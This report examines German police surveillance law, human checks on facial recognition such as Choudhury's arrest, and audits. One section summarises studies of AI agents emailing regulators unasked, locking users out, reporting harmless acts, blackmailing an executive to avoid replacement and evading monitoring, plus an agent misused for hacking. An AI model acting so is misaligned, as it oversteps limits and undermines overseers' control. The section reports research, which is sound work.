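CILIP's *Neues Bundespolizeigesetz in Kraft getreten* (2026) reports that a reformed law, in force since 28 October 2026, lets Germany's federal police, who guard borders, railways and airports, add behaviour detection and live facial recognition to their video surveillance. The governing parties added both powers late. Netzpolitik's *Der Bundestag hat das Zeitalter der automatisierten Überwachung eingeläutet* criticises them for revealing the changes only three days before the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, voted in July, leaving no time to consult experts.

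The July vote did not count because the law needed a majority of all members, not just of those present. ZDFheute's *Die Bundespolizei darf jetzt KI und Gesichtserkennung nutzen* reports that the Bundestag repeated the vote in September and that the upper house, the Bundesrat, also approved the law. The article gives examples of what the software may look for, such as somebody drawing a knife, swinging a fist or falling helplessly onto the tracks.

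Netzpolitik's *Bahnhofs-Kameras sollen Menschen und ihr Verhalten erkennen*, published before the July vote, explains the new powers. A judge must authorise live facial recognition, and two officers must check each match. Behaviour detection mostly directs officers' attention to a scene. The software may also follow a crime suspect from camera to camera automatically, so officers could be led to a stranger if it wrongly links two people. It may pick out people who stay unusually long in one place, which the government justifies as a way to prevent suicides. Critics expect that software looking for people lying down will single out the homeless.

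These powers let software select which of the many people in a station an officer looks at, but not stop or arrest anyone. The officer has no way to check the people it leaves out. This is a smaller loss of control than the one the German constitutional court warned about in 2023, because officials have set the categories in advance. Whether the software can learn new categories depends partly on what the police may use to train it.

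### The bills on training with police data

Germany's federal cabinet approved further bills in April 2026. The most important for self-learning systems is the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse in der Polizeiarbeit* (Bundesregierung, 2026), a draft law on digital police powers. It would allow the federal police and the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA) to use personal data they already hold to develop, test, change or train software, "including self-learning systems". They could do this, for example, if the work needed unaltered data or anonymizing it took disproportionate effort. They could not use data from especially intrusive measures, such as bugging homes.

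The agencies could also pass the data to private companies, whose staff would have to keep it secret and use it only for this purpose. According to junge Welt's *Dobrindts Lex Palantir* (2026), the interior ministry calls the provision an important building block for developing police software. That makes sense, because software developed without real police files may work badly on them. But the files also cover witnesses and victims, who did not give the police their details for software development.

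Permission to train a self-learning system doesn't necessarily cover letting it keep learning while officers rely on it. The bill's provisions on automated data analysis don't mention self-learning. The 2023 ruling requires lawmakers to exclude it explicitly only where police analyse data before there is an identifiable danger. The bill generally requires a danger, a suspected serious crime or facts suggesting that a particular person will soon commit one, so the drafters may have concluded that they didn't need an exclusion.

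Frequent retraining could blur the distinction. Suppose the BKA trained its analysis software every night on the day's files and installed the new version each morning. Each version would be fixed, but the system would change daily. People would remain in control only if somebody tested each version and could reject it. The training provision requires the agencies to prevent discriminatory algorithms but does not specify how, or how often they must test.

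The planned analysis software would be less independent than critics sometimes suggest. Netzpolitik called it a huge AI-supported database that would define suspects on its own. Under the bill, a senior official or an official qualified to serve as a judge would have to order each analysis, and the software could not connect directly to internet services. A companion bill on criminal procedure goes further and would require someone to start each analysis manually for a specific reason, according to the Bundestag's *Entwürfe zur Stärkung der digitalen Befugnisse von Ermittlungsbehörden* (2026).

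The criticism is partly true, though. Once an analysis starts, the software may find links between people, classify them, weight search criteria differently and leave out information it rates as unimportant. An officer could begin with one suspect and end with ten names no one had thought of, and might never see the information that would have cleared one of them.

Justice minister Stefanie Hubig promised in April that people, "not AI agents", would always decide in criminal proceedings, as taz's *Mehr Ermittlungsbefugnisse für Polizei* reports. The bill supports this by banning decisions that rest solely on an automated analysis if they put a person at a direct legal disadvantage or seriously affect them. However, Hubig's promise doesn't cover police work outside criminal proceedings. Because the ban applies only to decisions based "solely" on the analysis, it would probably still allow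 a decision by an officer who glances at the result and agrees with it.

At a parliamentary hearing on 21 September 2026, experts' positions on the bills ranged from approval, in some cases with requests for improvements, to complete rejection (Bundestag, *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse*, 2026). Critics had already objected over the summer. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, argues that the bills leave important questions about human control, discrimination and legal protection unanswered. She also fears that officers looking for specific information will search far more data than they need. The Greens called the bills too vague and wanted the government to develop and test suitable software with the police, the data protection commissioner and outside researchers before proposing new powers.

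The Bundesrat, however, raised no objections to the bill on police powers in June (Bundesrat 2026). The Bundestag sent the bills to its committees on 8 July. On 20 October the Bundestag's *Befugnisse zur automatisierten Datenanalyse* (2026) still referred to the analysis powers as planned, and there was no sign by early December that parliament had passed them. The federal analysis platform is also some way off. The government estimates that building it will cost about €41 million, spread over 2027 and 2028.

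A similar argument has begun over a bill on AI in migration offices. The Bundestag's *Gesetzentwurf zu KI in der Migrationsverwaltung umstritten* (2026) reports that, at a hearing on 23 November, Franziska Görlitz of the Society for Civil Rights, a German legal campaign group, objected that the offices could use personal data almost without limit to develop and train AI. If both bills pass, Germany will make it much easier to train government software on people's data without their consent, and let each agency decide how often the software changes.

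### AI agents that report people unasked

An AI agent that reads the same files may be able to send messages or change records as well as flag them. In May 2025, Anthropic described an example in the system card for Claude Opus 4, its report on the model's safety tests. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a made-up pharmaceutical company and found evidence that staff were falsifying drug trial results. It emailed American regulators about the fraud, though nobody had asked it to.

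The test set-up encouraged this behavior. Testers gave the model access to a command line and email, showed it flagrant wrongdoing, and told it to act boldly according to its values. Anthropic wrote that under these conditions the model would "frequently" take drastic steps, which also included locking users out of their systems, but it did not publish a rate. It said earlier models had done similar things less readily, and warned that an agent with incomplete or misleading information could accuse the wrong people.

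*Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025), by Kushal Agrawal, Frank Xiao and colleagues, tested the behaviour more systematically. They staged various cases of misconduct and gave models ordinary tasks that would bring the evidence to their attention. How often the models told outsiders varied widely between model families. Models did so much more often when urged to act morally, and less often when the task was more complicated or when they had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow.

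These results suggest that an agent working through police files would report people less often than Anthropic's test implies, because its work would probably be complicated and specified in detail. But an agency might instruct an agent to be vigilant and put public safety first, which resembles the moral urging that raised reporting rates. No test has closely reproduced police work, so it's hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

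Mistaken reports may be a bigger problem than justified ones. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool for testing models automatically, and described models that sometimes tried to report companies for explicitly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. The models seemed to react to the pattern of a cover-up story rather than to any harm. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes a model running a simulated vending machine business that mistakenly acted as though it had closed the business. When the usual $2 daily fee kept coming out of its account, it tried to report a financial crime to the FBI.

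Such errors would matter much more in surveillance because it involves so many files. An agent that wrongly reported one harmless file in 10,000 would produce 1,000 false accusations from a database of 10 million. Each report might also look convincing, since the agent could quote real records and explain why they seemed suspicious.

Agents can also use what they read against the people in charge of them. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), models managing a fictional company's email learned that an executive planned to replace them and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement. Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real, compared with 7% when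 it stated that it was in a test. This difference makes the high rates harder to dismiss as play-acting, although a model's statements may not reveal what it treats as true.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have replaced them several times since, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current ones. Anthropic knew of no such blackmail in real use when it published the study. Researchers have also found that models can sometimes get around monitoring in tests. The experiments show that an agent can take serious action on private information without instructions, but they do not measure how often one would do so in an ordinary job.

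### Police and intelligence use of agents

Police and intelligence services have started to use AI agents, though public information is patchy. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported on Overwatch, a product from the American company Massive Blue that creates fictional people who chat with suspects online. Its characters included a student protester and a child whom traffickers might approach. Pinal County in Arizona agreed to pay $360,000 for it, but the reporters found no arrests resulting from it. The characters talk to people rather than just flagging them, and public documents do not make clear how closely officers supervise the conversations.

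Later that year, 404 Media reported that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement had paid more than $600,000 to AI Solutions 87, a company that advertises AI agents for finding people and mapping their networks. The payment is evidence of what the agency wanted to buy, but it doesn't show what the AI agents do with the people they find.

The clearest case of an AI agent doing intelligence work involves spying on organisations rather than monitoring a population. In November 2025, Anthropic announced that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code agent to attack about 30 targets, including companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The agent did 80% to 90% of the work, which included looking for weaknesses, stealing passwords and sorting the stolen data by likely value. People chose the targets and stepped in at only four to six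 important points in each operation. They also had to check the agent's results, because it reported passwords that didn't work.

The agent in that campaign did not escape human control. Its operators got it to do what they wanted by falsely presenting the work as legitimate security testing. If intelligence services start using agents on whole populations, the most immediate effect may be that a few people can do work that once required a large department, which is what critics who worry mainly about the operators fear.

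Berliner Zeitung's *Geheimdienste dürfen künftig hacken, Daten mit KI auswerten und Wohnungen betreten* reports that the Bundestag voted in November 2026 to let Germany's foreign and domestic intelligence services analyse large amounts of data with AI and carry out their own cyberattacks. A new independent council must approve the most intrusive measures in advance. The law does not show that either service uses AI agents, and because the services work in secret, the public might not find out if one did. Clara Bünger, a member of parliament for the Left party, warned of an "uncontrollable apparatus", by which she meant the services rather than their software.

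## Does a human check catch the machine's mistakes?

Most surveillance systems still leave the decision to a person, so a lot depends on how often that person notices the software's mistakes. Reviewers reject the great majority of false alarms from cameras used to detect fights or guns, because a second look usually shows whether the alarm is real. They do much worse with face recognition, where they have to compare two strangers who look alike after the software has marked them as a possible match.

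### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can lead to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may act on a wrong alert, such as a false match, or overlook something because the machine didn't flag it. Researchers know more about the first kind, since the second leaves few traces.

The way software presents its results influences the person checking them. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes an earlier experiment with fingerprint examiners, who use software that lists the stored prints most similar to one from a crime scene. The researchers secretly shuffled the lists. Examiners spent more time on whichever print came first and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was. They were working professionals, so experience doesn't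 seem to prevent this bias.

The share of alerts that are false also affects how reviewers respond. If nearly every alert is false, reviewers get used to dismissing them and may dismiss a real one, but they get used to agreeing if nearly every alert is right. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites a study in which people checked pairs of photographs. Participants missed a quarter of the mismatches when half the pairs showed two different people, and nearly half when only 10% did.

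When the software is more accurate, reviewers therefore miss a larger share of its false matches, though fewer mistakes get through overall. At those rates, if 500 of 1,000 matches were false, reviewers would miss 125, or a quarter of them. If 100 were false, they would miss about 50, or half. In London, where about one alert in 200 is false, an officer could work for months without seeing a false one.

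Reviewers may also have only seconds to decide, and they may expect more blame for ignoring an alert than for acting on it. Suppose a school principal expects 1,000 times as much blame for ignoring a real gun as for calling the police over a harmless object. Calling then makes sense for the principal whenever the chance of a gun is above about 0.1%, so the principal can doubt an alert and still pass it on.

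### Experiments on checking faces

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured how much people are swayed by being told whether two faces match. They gave 376 volunteers in Maryland 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper, with no time limit, and analysed the answers of the 343 who also recognised some celebrities correctly. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which supposedly came from a computer or another human. Each pair carried one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so the labels contained no information.

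| Label on the pair | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% |

The "same person" label raised the share of false matches that volunteers accepted from 19% to 25%. They still rejected three-quarters of the false matches, so they were not following the label blindly. Labels from a human swayed them as much as labels from a computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify a face than a computer's.

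Howard and colleagues also asked whether the labels distracted people from the faces or changed how much likeness they demanded. Signal detection theory measures how well people tell the pairs apart as *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and how strict they are as −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)), where *H* is the share of same-person pairs accepted, *F* is the share of different-person pairs accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. The volunteers told the pairs apart about equally well under both labels, scoring 1.24 under "same" and 1.38 under "different", with overlapping margins of error. But they demanded less likeness under "same", where strictness was 0.05, compared with 0.27 under "different". Telling reviewers to pay more attention may therefore not help much.

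In a more recent experiment, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 Americans 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants answered on their own, saw the verdict of a simulated recognition system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but they would have scored 92.3% by agreeing with every verdict. They overruled many correct verdicts and accepted wrong ones.

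When the system was wrong about a pair, seeing its verdict reduced the number of correct answers by 44% for pairs shown for two seconds, 45% for five seconds and 31% for ten. The differences between these figures could be due to chance, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time. Confidence seemed to matter more than viewing time. Participants switched to the wrong verdict 33% of the time when they had been guessing and 6.7% of the time when they had felt certain. Police reviewers can usually look at the faces again after seeing the verdict, but participants could not, so the experiment may exaggerate how readily people accept a wrong verdict.

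People probably defer to the software more when a face is harder to judge. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the software's decisions had more influence when the faces were masked. Police often have to judge blurred or partly hidden faces from security cameras.

Researchers disagree about whether reviewers should see how confident the software is. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, 16 of them mismatched, with the output of a system that got every pair right. One group saw a similarity score and the other saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups were about equally good at telling faces apart, but the group that saw only the labels drifted towards answering "match" and was overconfident about the pairs that were hardest for the system. Nobody in either group equalled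 the system's perfect score.

Stewart and Kukucka found that scores can also mislead. They asked 149 people to compare a suspect's picture with three candidates, none of whom was the suspect, and gave each candidate a random score. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as more similar to the suspect (4.2 on average) than the one with a score of 84 (3.2). The scores did not affect whom they picked as the criminal, but in a second task a criminal record did. In that task, 51% of those who picked someone chose the man who had supposedly committed similar crimes, when an even split would have been 33%.

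The two results are compatible because Mueller and colleagues used real scores, which helped people notice doubtful pairs, while Stewart and Kukucka's scores were meaningless. It is more worrying that 74% and 57% of participants in the two tasks accused somebody innocent by picking one of the three candidates instead of answering "none of them".

These volunteers were mostly amateurs, but many officials are no better. Passport officers in one study did about as well as untrained people, according to Mueller and colleagues, although specialist facial examiners do much better. Besides looking at two pictures, police can ask for a name, check an alibi or find out where somebody lives, which the experiments leave out.

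### What observers saw in London in 2019

Fussey and Murray (2019), the first independent researchers to watch London police check live facial recognition alerts, found that officers caught only about half of the system's mistakes. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* studied the technology when it was still experimental. They attended six of the ten trials the force held between 2016 and 2019, from June 2018 to February 2019, and analysed 42 matches.

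Officers judged 16 of the 42 alerts not credible and accepted the other 26. They lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one. If all 16 rejections were correct, officers caught 16 of 30 mistakes, excluding any among the four people they lost. Fussey and Murray noted that officers tended to assume they should act on an alert.

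Davies (2019), reporting for ABC News, wrote that 81% of the suspects flagged were innocent. That figure includes everyone except the eight confirmed matches, even the four people who got away and the 16 whom nobody stopped. The observers could confirm only 14 wrong matches, a third of those flagged, though the true share was probably much higher.

Since then, the software has improved far more than the officers' checks. In the year to September 2025, officers did not stop four of the ten people the software falsely flagged. That is no better than the earlier 16 out of 30, though both samples are too small for a firm comparison. An alert in London is now much less likely to lead to a wrongful stop, mainly because the software makes fewer mistakes.

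By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition, according to POST, the British parliament's research service. *The rise of facial recognition policing* (Wilding, 2026) reports that forces scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before. A stop can also take longer than the force's figures for 2025 suggest. Officers questioned Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, for more than 20 minutes after an alert.

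### The cancelled alert in Baltimore

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was waiting for a lift outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had finished football practice and eaten a bag of crisps. The school's cameras use gun-detection software called Omnilert, which flagged him.

According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m. The official human check worked. Within two minutes, the school system's head of safety, one of its safety managers and a safe schools official working with the county police had looked at the picture and cancelled the alert.

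The school's principal had also received the alert. According to the local news outlet The Banner, the principal opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. Maryland's inspector general for education found that somebody zooming in on a phone could easily miss the separate text saying that staff had cancelled the alert. The principal tried to reach the safety staff and, at 7:17, told the police officer assigned to the school about the alert. Because it was after school hours, the officer called the local police station.

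The first patrol arrived at 7:23 in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The report stemmed from a computer's guess about a picture, which three people had already rejected. Allen told The Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag. WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert* reports that several officers then looked at the picture and agreed that it looked more like a bag than a gun.

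Nobody seems to have shown them the picture beforehand. The police department could probably have found out about the cancellation too, since ten of the 15 people who received the alert worked there. The case is a poor example of automation bias among the reviewers, because they made the right decision in about a minute. The system let an unreviewed alert reach people outside the review, and their calls continued after the reviewers had finished.

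Myriam Rogers, the county's superintendent of schools, said the program had done its job by raising an alert for people to check. That is a fair description of the software. Staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required the police, so reviewers have stopped many false alarms. But a system that produces so many false alarms depends on every cancellation reaching everyone who saw the alert.

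It isn't clear what the software mistook for a gun. The company attributed the alert to lighting on the bag, while the inspector general concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand had set it off. The inspector general could not confirm that staff had attended training, because the school system had no attendance records. The recommendations included reviewing how many people receive alerts, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and training senior staff and police twice a year.

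### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In Choudhury's case, the people responsible for the check made the mistake themselves, though they had far more time to avoid it. Choudhury was a 26-year-old software engineer who lived in Southampton. The police had his photograph only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the picture.

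Thames Valley Police were looking for a man who had committed a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. They compared a security camera picture with the roughly 19 million custody photographs in the national database, and the software suggested Choudhury. In such searches, the investigating officer is supposed to check any match the trained operator passes on. The force says its officers made their own visual assessment and concluded that Choudhury matched the suspect.

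*How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026) lists reasons the police should have hesitated. Choudhury lived far from the burglary and had no convictions, and his photograph was more than four years old. Gould is his solicitor and so has an interest in making the police look careless, but officers could have checked all these facts without leaving the office. National guidance told them to treat a match only as a lead.

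In January 2026, officers from a second force, Hampshire, arrested Choudhury at home at Thames Valley's request. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that he offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the crime, but the officers still took him into custody. He spent nearly ten hours there before Thames Valley officers came to interview him and saw at once that he was not the man in the footage. Choudhury thought the suspect looked about 18, with lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard.

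The check that finally worked involved the same kind of comparison as the one that failed, but the interviewing officers saw Choudhury in person rather than in an old photograph, and they were no longer choosing from a list of lookalikes. Resemblance is weak evidence when software searches 19 million faces, because it is likely to find someone who resembles almost any suspect.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". They denied that it was unlawful or involved racial profiling, saying that officers had judged the pictures for themselves. Both statements could be true if biased software matched his face and officers then failed to reject the match. Tests at certain settings found false-positive rates of 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. An officer told Choudhury that the case need not be raised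 as a lesson for the wider organisation because the technology was already under review. He is seeking damages for false imprisonment and breaches of data protection, human rights and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*.

Reviewers can err by overriding the software's ranking as well as by trusting it too much. South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom they had wrongly arrested over a stalking case and held for 13 hours. He was 32nd on the software's list of possible matches, so someone picked him over 31 faces that the software had rated as more similar.

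### Can a human check make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and government at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) examines 41 such policies. They assume that people can oversee the algorithms, but Green argues that the evidence suggests people mostly can't. The requirement then gives a false sense of security, and agencies adopt flawed or controversial software they might otherwise have rejected. When something goes wrong, agencies and suppliers can blame the person who was supposed to catch it.

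In Britain, Wilding found that police forces knew the national database search was more biased at lower thresholds, but lobbied to use them to get more possible matches. They argued that the bias posed little risk because people would make the final decision about an arrest. The promise of a human check therefore helped to justify software settings that produced more errors. It is not public whether such a setting led to Choudhury's arrest.

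The best reply to Green is that people do catch mistakes, often in large numbers. Police in Mannheim dismissed nearly 1,400 irrelevant alerts from the behaviour cameras, and European officials rejected at least five in six matches among air passengers. Without those reviewers, many more innocent people would have had trouble with the police. Even in Hua and colleagues' experiment, people did better with the software than on their own, so an agency that waited for nearly perfect reviewers before using software might make more errors.

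Human reviewers are good at catching the software's mistakes when they can see or look up something it didn't take into account, such as the rest of the scene or a passenger's file. They don't have this advantage when they compare the same two faces as the software, and people tend to have trouble with the same pairs that software often gets wrong.

Green also doesn't propose removing people. He wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that using it is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and to put this evidence to the public for approval. The disagreement is mainly about the burden of proof. British police forces would have trouble meeting his standard. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that they make more than 300,000 searches of stored images a year, but inspectors found they generally could not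 show that the searches had clearly improved performance.

### Making review work better

Training is the most common recommendation, but its value depends on what it teaches. Stewart and Kukucka report that courses in comparing faces have small and inconsistent benefits. Teaching officers what a match means looks more promising, because many don't know. HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* (November 2026) that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to back up a match with further enquiries. A match does not count as evidence of identity, but in a government survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third got this wrong or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible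 users responded, so the figures for all users may differ.

A second reviewer helps most if they don't know the first one's verdict, because Howard and colleagues found that people follow a human's verdict as readily as a computer's. Suppose the first reviewer accepts 25% of false matches, as volunteers did when told the faces were the "same person". If the second reviewer knows the verdict and also accepts 25%, about 6% get past both, compared with about 5% if the second sees only the faces and accepts 19%. The gain from hiding the verdict is small, and both figures assume that the reviewers make unrelated mistakes, which is usually untrue because a close lookalike will fool most people. The EU's rule that two people must separately confirm a match will have the same weakness if both only look at the pictures.

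Stewart and Kukucka suggest that the software could shuffle the candidates and hide their scores and criminal records until the reviewer has recorded a decision. The reviewer could then look at the scores, which Mueller and colleagues found useful, and explain any change of mind. Police could also add faces of people who cannot have committed the crime, such as people who were already dead. If a reviewer picks one of them, the force learns of the mistake without arresting anybody, and over time it can estimate how often its reviewers are wrong.

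Extra time is useful if officers spend it gathering new evidence. Comparing two faces for ten seconds may be better than comparing them for two, but the police would have learned more by calling Choudhury's employer than by studying his photograph for another hour. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the burglary case was too urgent for a call.

Reviewers also need the authority to stop what the software has started. The safety staff in Baltimore could cancel an alert but could not stop the principal from reporting it. The Hampshire officers were carrying out another force's request and did not pause it despite Choudhury's evidence of where he had been. A clear rule against making an arrest before checking the suspect's alibi would have given them a reason to refuse.

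Blame could also begin to encourage checking. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports on Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested for cheque fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, a federal judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, and let Osorio's lawsuit against the detective go ahead. The department's policy already said that a match was only a lead, but a detective who might be held personally liable for a wrongful arrest has a stronger reason to check.

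## Do audits find failures, and does anything change afterwards?

A lawsuit like Osorio's can expose one bad arrest, while auditors look for faults that recur across thousands of cases, and they usually find some. Whether anything changes afterwards depends a good deal on who gets the results, because the people who can switch a system off often rely on it.

Surveillance auditors do three jobs. In an accuracy test, they compare the software's answers with known answers. This can show that a program confuses some groups' faces more than others', but not whether the police had a good reason to look for anyone. In a check of data handling, they go through policies, training records and deletion rules. They may find that a force keeps photographs too long without learning how often its matches are wrong. In a review of use, they look at who searched for what, and why. This is the best way to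 catch an officer who tracks a former partner, but it requires a log, and it works much better if officers give honest reasons for their searches.

### Testing the software

British police use software from the German company Cognitec to search the custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office has chosen an algorithm from the French company Idemia to replace it, and had the National Physical Laboratory test both.

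The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of Cognitec's software using photographs of 401 volunteers. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches in a database of about 180,000 faces that included a picture of the volunteer being searched for, and 3,914 searches after removing that picture. Any face the software returned in the second set was therefore someone else's.

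Without a threshold, Cognitec ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But a search without a threshold always returns somebody, even if the person searched for isn't in the database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) used the same photographs, so the table can compare the two companies' algorithms, although they score likeness on different scales. The last five columns give the share of searches that returned a stranger when the right person was not in the database.

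| Algorithm and threshold | Right person found | Everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitec, 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Cognitec, 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Cognitec, 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| Cognitec, 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| Cognitec, 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |
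| Idemia, 3052 to 3981 | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Idemia, 2212 | 100% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% |
| Idemia, 2010 | 100% | 5.0% | 3.5% | 6.3% | 6.6% | 9.1% |

At a threshold of 0.80, Cognitec returned a stranger in 9.9% of searches for Black women but 0.1% of searches for white women. The figure for Black men was 0.4%, so race alone doesn't explain the gap. A threshold of 0.90 eliminates the false matches, but the software then misses 8% of the people in the database overall and 17% of the Black men in it.

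A false match in this kind of search mostly harms the stranger in the database, who may become a suspect. People who look alike tend to share a race and sex. The laboratory calculated which groups those strangers would come from if the police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, white men would be 69% of the people sought but 29% of the strangers ranked first. Asian men would be 7% of the people sought and 27% of the strangers. The test database held equal numbers from each group, unlike the real one, so these shares illustrate the problem but don't predict its size.

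Idemia's software did far better than Cognitec's. The highest score it gave any stranger was 3,051 and the lowest it gave a correct match was 3,981, so any threshold between the two produced no errors. The laboratory had to lower the threshold to see whom the software would confuse. At 2,212, it returned strangers about three and a half times as often for Black women as for white women, and the differences between groups could have been due to chance. For Cognitec at 0.80, the ratio was about a hundred.

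A perfect score on this test does not guarantee perfect searches. If one person in 200 had a lookalike close enough to cause a false match, a test with 401 people would have about a 13% chance of missing the problem. The volunteers' faces were in focus and close to the camera, while the police often search with a frame from a shop's security camera. The laboratory warns that poorer pictures can change the match scores, so the gap between right and wrong matches may shrink or vanish.

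Larger databases also produce more false matches. The national database holds about 19 million photographs, roughly a hundred times as many as the test used. With the same mix of faces, Cognitec's 2.7% at 0.80 would become an average of about three wrong matches per search, which officers would then have to rule out.

### A correction that lasted weeks

Police chiefs learned about Cognitec's bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold. This greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about losing leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month. Biometric Update, summarising the police inspectorate's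 report, puts both the notice to chief constables and the reversal in November 2024, but on either account the higher threshold lasted only a few weeks.

The forces' complaint might have been fair. In the laboratory, Cognitec lost only about 8% of its correct matches even when the threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.90. If real searches behaved the same way, most of the possible matches that disappeared in 2024 were strangers, and the police lost little. But blurred pictures get lower scores even when they show the right person, so the higher threshold may also have removed many good leads. We can't tell which happened from the two percentages. A force could find out by rerunning a few hundred searches from solved cases, where it knows the right person, at both settings.

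The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold the police use now. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says that at the operational setting the software finds more than 99% of people who are in the database. In the laboratory's results, Cognitec reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the gap between groups is large, so the police may be using a threshold in that range.

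The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, had also been unaware of the bias found in the test, so it could hardly have acted on it. Its deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

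By the time the Home Office published the results in December 2025, the police had reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office had asked the inspectorate to investigate. But the police kept using Cognitec. The Home Office estimates that police run about 25,000 searches a month, which would mean they have run more than 600,000 since their chiefs first heard of the problem. The Home Office planned to test the Idemia algorithm in early 2026, and the inspectorate now wants a new national system in place by December 2027. The inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

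Essex Police reacted differently to a similar warning. The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) notes that the force paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, before the regulator's auditors arrived. The force had earlier reported only one false match in 383,000 scans, but so few known errors did not rule out bias. Pausing may have been easier for Essex because it could still send officers out without the vans, whereas no force has another way to search 19 million photographs.

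### Checking how the police handle data

The ICO has audited the police forces that use facial recognition, one at a time and with their agreement. Its *Executive summary of the South Wales Police and Gwent Police audit report* describes the first audit as "consensual". Auditors read policies, interview staff, inspect records and watch demonstrations of the technology. They do not run faces through the software to test its accuracy.

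By August 2026 the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had finished five audits of police forces, covering South Wales and Gwent together, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. Its *Facial recognition in policing* reports 107 recommendations. Forces generally had a documented legal basis for using the technology, and in live deployments they were careful not to use more data than they needed. They did worse with retrospective searches. Some lacked clear senior oversight or good records of what personal information they used. The ICO called for urgent attention to where forces got the pictures they searched with, how long they kept them, and whether they checked for accuracy and bias.

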